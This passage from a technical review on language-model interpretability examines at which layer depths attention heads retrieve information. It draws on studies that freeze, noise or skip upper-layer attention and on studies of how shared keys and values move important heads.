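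This scoring method favours late layers because it assumes that a head's output reaches the logits directly, which is more accurate near the top. But activation patching also placed the ten most important heads in the upper layers of Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, so the bias can't explain the whole result.

Retrieval may not need the final layers, even where they work well. *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026) trains 16 heads to rank passages by their relevance to a question. Heads from layers 17 to 24 and from layers 28 to 35 did nearly as well as the standard selection, while heads from layers 10 to 17 did clearly worse. Few of the heads from layers 17 to 24 were in the standard selection, so many heads in the middle of a model can apparently learn retrieval.

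### Do the top layers need attention at all?

If models mainly retrieved information in their final layers, disturbing attention there should ruin their answers. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested this in four models with 6 to 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They made three kinds of change, each from a chosen layer upwards and without any retraining:

- Freezing: the later layers attend to earlier tokens as they were at the chosen layer.
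- Noise: random vectors of the same length replace the residual streams of all earlier tokens at the chosen layer.
- Skipping: the later layers keep their MLPs but have no attention.

The table shows roughly how far up the model each change had to start before it did little or no harm.

| Task | Model | Freezing | Noise | Skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a country's capital | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Yi 6B | Layer 15 | Layers 20–25 | Layers 20–25 |
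| Answering from a passage | Llama 2 7B | Layers 18–20 | Layers 25–27 | Layer 27 |
| Answering from a passage | Yi 6B | Layer 25 | Never | Never |
| Answering from a passage | Mistral 7B | Layer 30 | Never | Never |
| One-digit arithmetic | Llemma 7B | Layer 16 | Layer 29 | Never |

The upper layers can still retrieve information from earlier tokens under freezing. If freezing does no harm, the earlier tokens already contained everything the upper layers needed from them. Noise and skipping are better tests of whether the upper layers still have to read other tokens.

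For capitals, the sharp heads mostly aren't in the upper layers. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz confirmed this by taking a prompt that asks for Italy's capital and replacing the residual stream at "Italy" with the one at "France" from another prompt. The models answered "Paris" when the swap was made in the lower two thirds of the layers and "Rome" when it was made in the top third, because by then the information needed from the country's name had already reached the final token.

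Answering from a passage is closer to a lookup in the text, and the results on this task support late retrieval. Llama 2 needed attention up to about 84% of its depth, and the other two models never fully recovered from noise or skipping. On news summaries, Yi again did not need attention in its top layers, but noise clearly lowered the scores of Llama 2 and Mistral. The finding that top-layer attention is dispensable therefore holds best for short questions about learned facts.

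In arithmetic, skipping attention reduced accuracy to chance no matter which layer the skipping started from. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that the model needs attention throughout because every token in a sum matters. But noise in the top tenth of the layers was harmless, so the model did not need to read the numbers there. Skipping attention also removes what a head adds by attending to the current token, and any fixed vector it adds by attending to a sink. Accuracy may have fallen simply because the MLPs don't work properly when the residual stream is altered in this way.

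*Hopscotch* (2025) gives some support to this explanation. It learns which attention layers to skip and how to rescale the outputs of the remaining parts. It could skip up to seven attention layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with an average loss of less than 3%, and the rescaling kept the residual stream much closer to the original. So newer models also have attention layers that can be skipped with little loss, although *Hopscotch* can choose them anywhere in the model.

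*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* uses causal interventions to reach a broader conclusion that the second half of the layers does not build further on intermediate results from earlier layers. Late heads could still copy tokens, because copying requires only the token's identity. But the lookback in Llama 3 70B seems to be an exception, since the model retrieves an order tag in the lower half of its layers and uses it in the upper half to fetch the drink.

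### How architecture moves the heads

Many newer models save memory by letting several heads share keys and values. Qwen2.5 7B has 28 heads per layer but only four sets of keys and values, so seven heads with different queries share each set. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared three Qwen2.5 models with three Pythia models, in which every head has its own keys and values. He removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until performance on a task had fallen by 80%.

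| Task | Removals needed in Pythia | Removals needed in Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name ("Mary and John …") | 2 to 5 | 1 |
| Induction (Pythia 1.4B and 6.9B only) | 22 to 28 | 2 to 6 |
| Recalling facts known to all models in the family | 50 to 135 | 1 |

Part of this difference follows from the design, because disrupting one shared set of keys and values affects every head that uses it. The most important heads for choosing names were also in different places. In Pythia, they were at 53% to 75% of the depth. In Qwen2.5, the most important head was in the last layer of the 0.5B model but in the first layer of the 1.5B and 7B models. Those two models also depended on the first layer for facts. Removing all the heads in that layer lowered accuracy by 97% and 93%.

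A first-layer head is very unlikely to be retrieving the answer, because at that point the final token's stream contains nothing about Mary, John or the sentence they appear in. The head could be doing something else that the rest of the model relies on, such as joining the parts of a word or marking a name as repeated. Venkatesh found that removing heads in other layers did little damage, but this doesn't rule that out, because the first layer feeds every layer above it. He also acknowledges that the two families differ in their training data and tokenizers, so sharing keys and values may not be the cause.

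Heads that share keys can behave differently. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) finds that 4% to 9% of heads in four models are retrieval heads. In the Qwen model, where each group of seven heads shares the same keys, groups with at least one retrieval head contained 2.1 on average, and only 3.7% of these groups consisted entirely of retrieval heads. The differences within a group must come from the queries.

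The model in *Through the Bottleneck* goes further and computes all of a layer's values and the content part of its keys from one compressed vector of 128 numbers. It has 114 million parameters and 24 layers. All five of its induction heads are in layer 13, at 54% of the depth. S and colleagues think that compression forces induction heads together because they all depend on the same vector. They did not train a matching model without compression, so the position could be an accident of this one training run.

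Their probes suggest why copying heads might be absent from some of the later layers. In the first layer, a probe on the compressed vector identified the current token with 94% of the accuracy of a probe on the full residual stream. That figure fell to 76% in layer 13 and 35% in layer 21, then recovered to 84% in the last layer. A head in layer 21 would therefore often copy values that lack the token's identity.

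### The same behaviour at different depths

The table brings together the locations from these studies and from the circuits described in earlier sections.

| Behaviour | Model | Depth | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 12 models, up to 7B | Early to middle | Attention on repeated random tokens | Yin and Steinhardt |
| Induction | 114M, compressed attention | 54% | Attention on short stories | S and colleagues |
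| Finding a repeated passage | Qwen3 30B | Almost all in the upper half | Attention between the copies | Zhou and colleagues |
| Finding an answer in a long text | Llama 3.1 8B | 9–88% | Attention on the answer | Ma and colleagues |
| Recalling facts | GPT-2, 48 layers | Mostly 50–95% | Reading the heads' weights | Geva and colleagues |
| Recalling an athlete's sport | Pythia 2.8B | 53% | Direct effect on the answer | Google DeepMind |
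| Recalling facts | Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B | 4% | Ablation | Venkatesh |
| Choosing the right name | Pythia 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B | 75%, 54%, 53% | Ablation | Venkatesh |
| Fetching a character's drink | Llama 3 70B | 65–70% | Patching | Prakash and colleagues |
| Suppressing a repeated word | GPT-2 Small | 92% | Weights and ablation | McDougall and colleagues |

The layers in which sharp heads are found depend partly on the method used to identify them. Ablation tends to favour early heads, because removing one disturbs every layer above it. Measuring a head's direct effect on the logits favours late heads, because early heads often affect the logits through other components. Selecting heads by their attention scores avoids both biases, but it includes heads whose output the model may not use.

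Apart from the first-layer results in Qwen2.5, the heads that fetch an answer for the final token are mostly between the middle and about three quarters of the way up the model. Induction heads are often lower. There is less evidence for sharp heads in the final quarter, and the clearest case, copy suppression, comes from a model with only 12 layers, where the final quarter is three layers.
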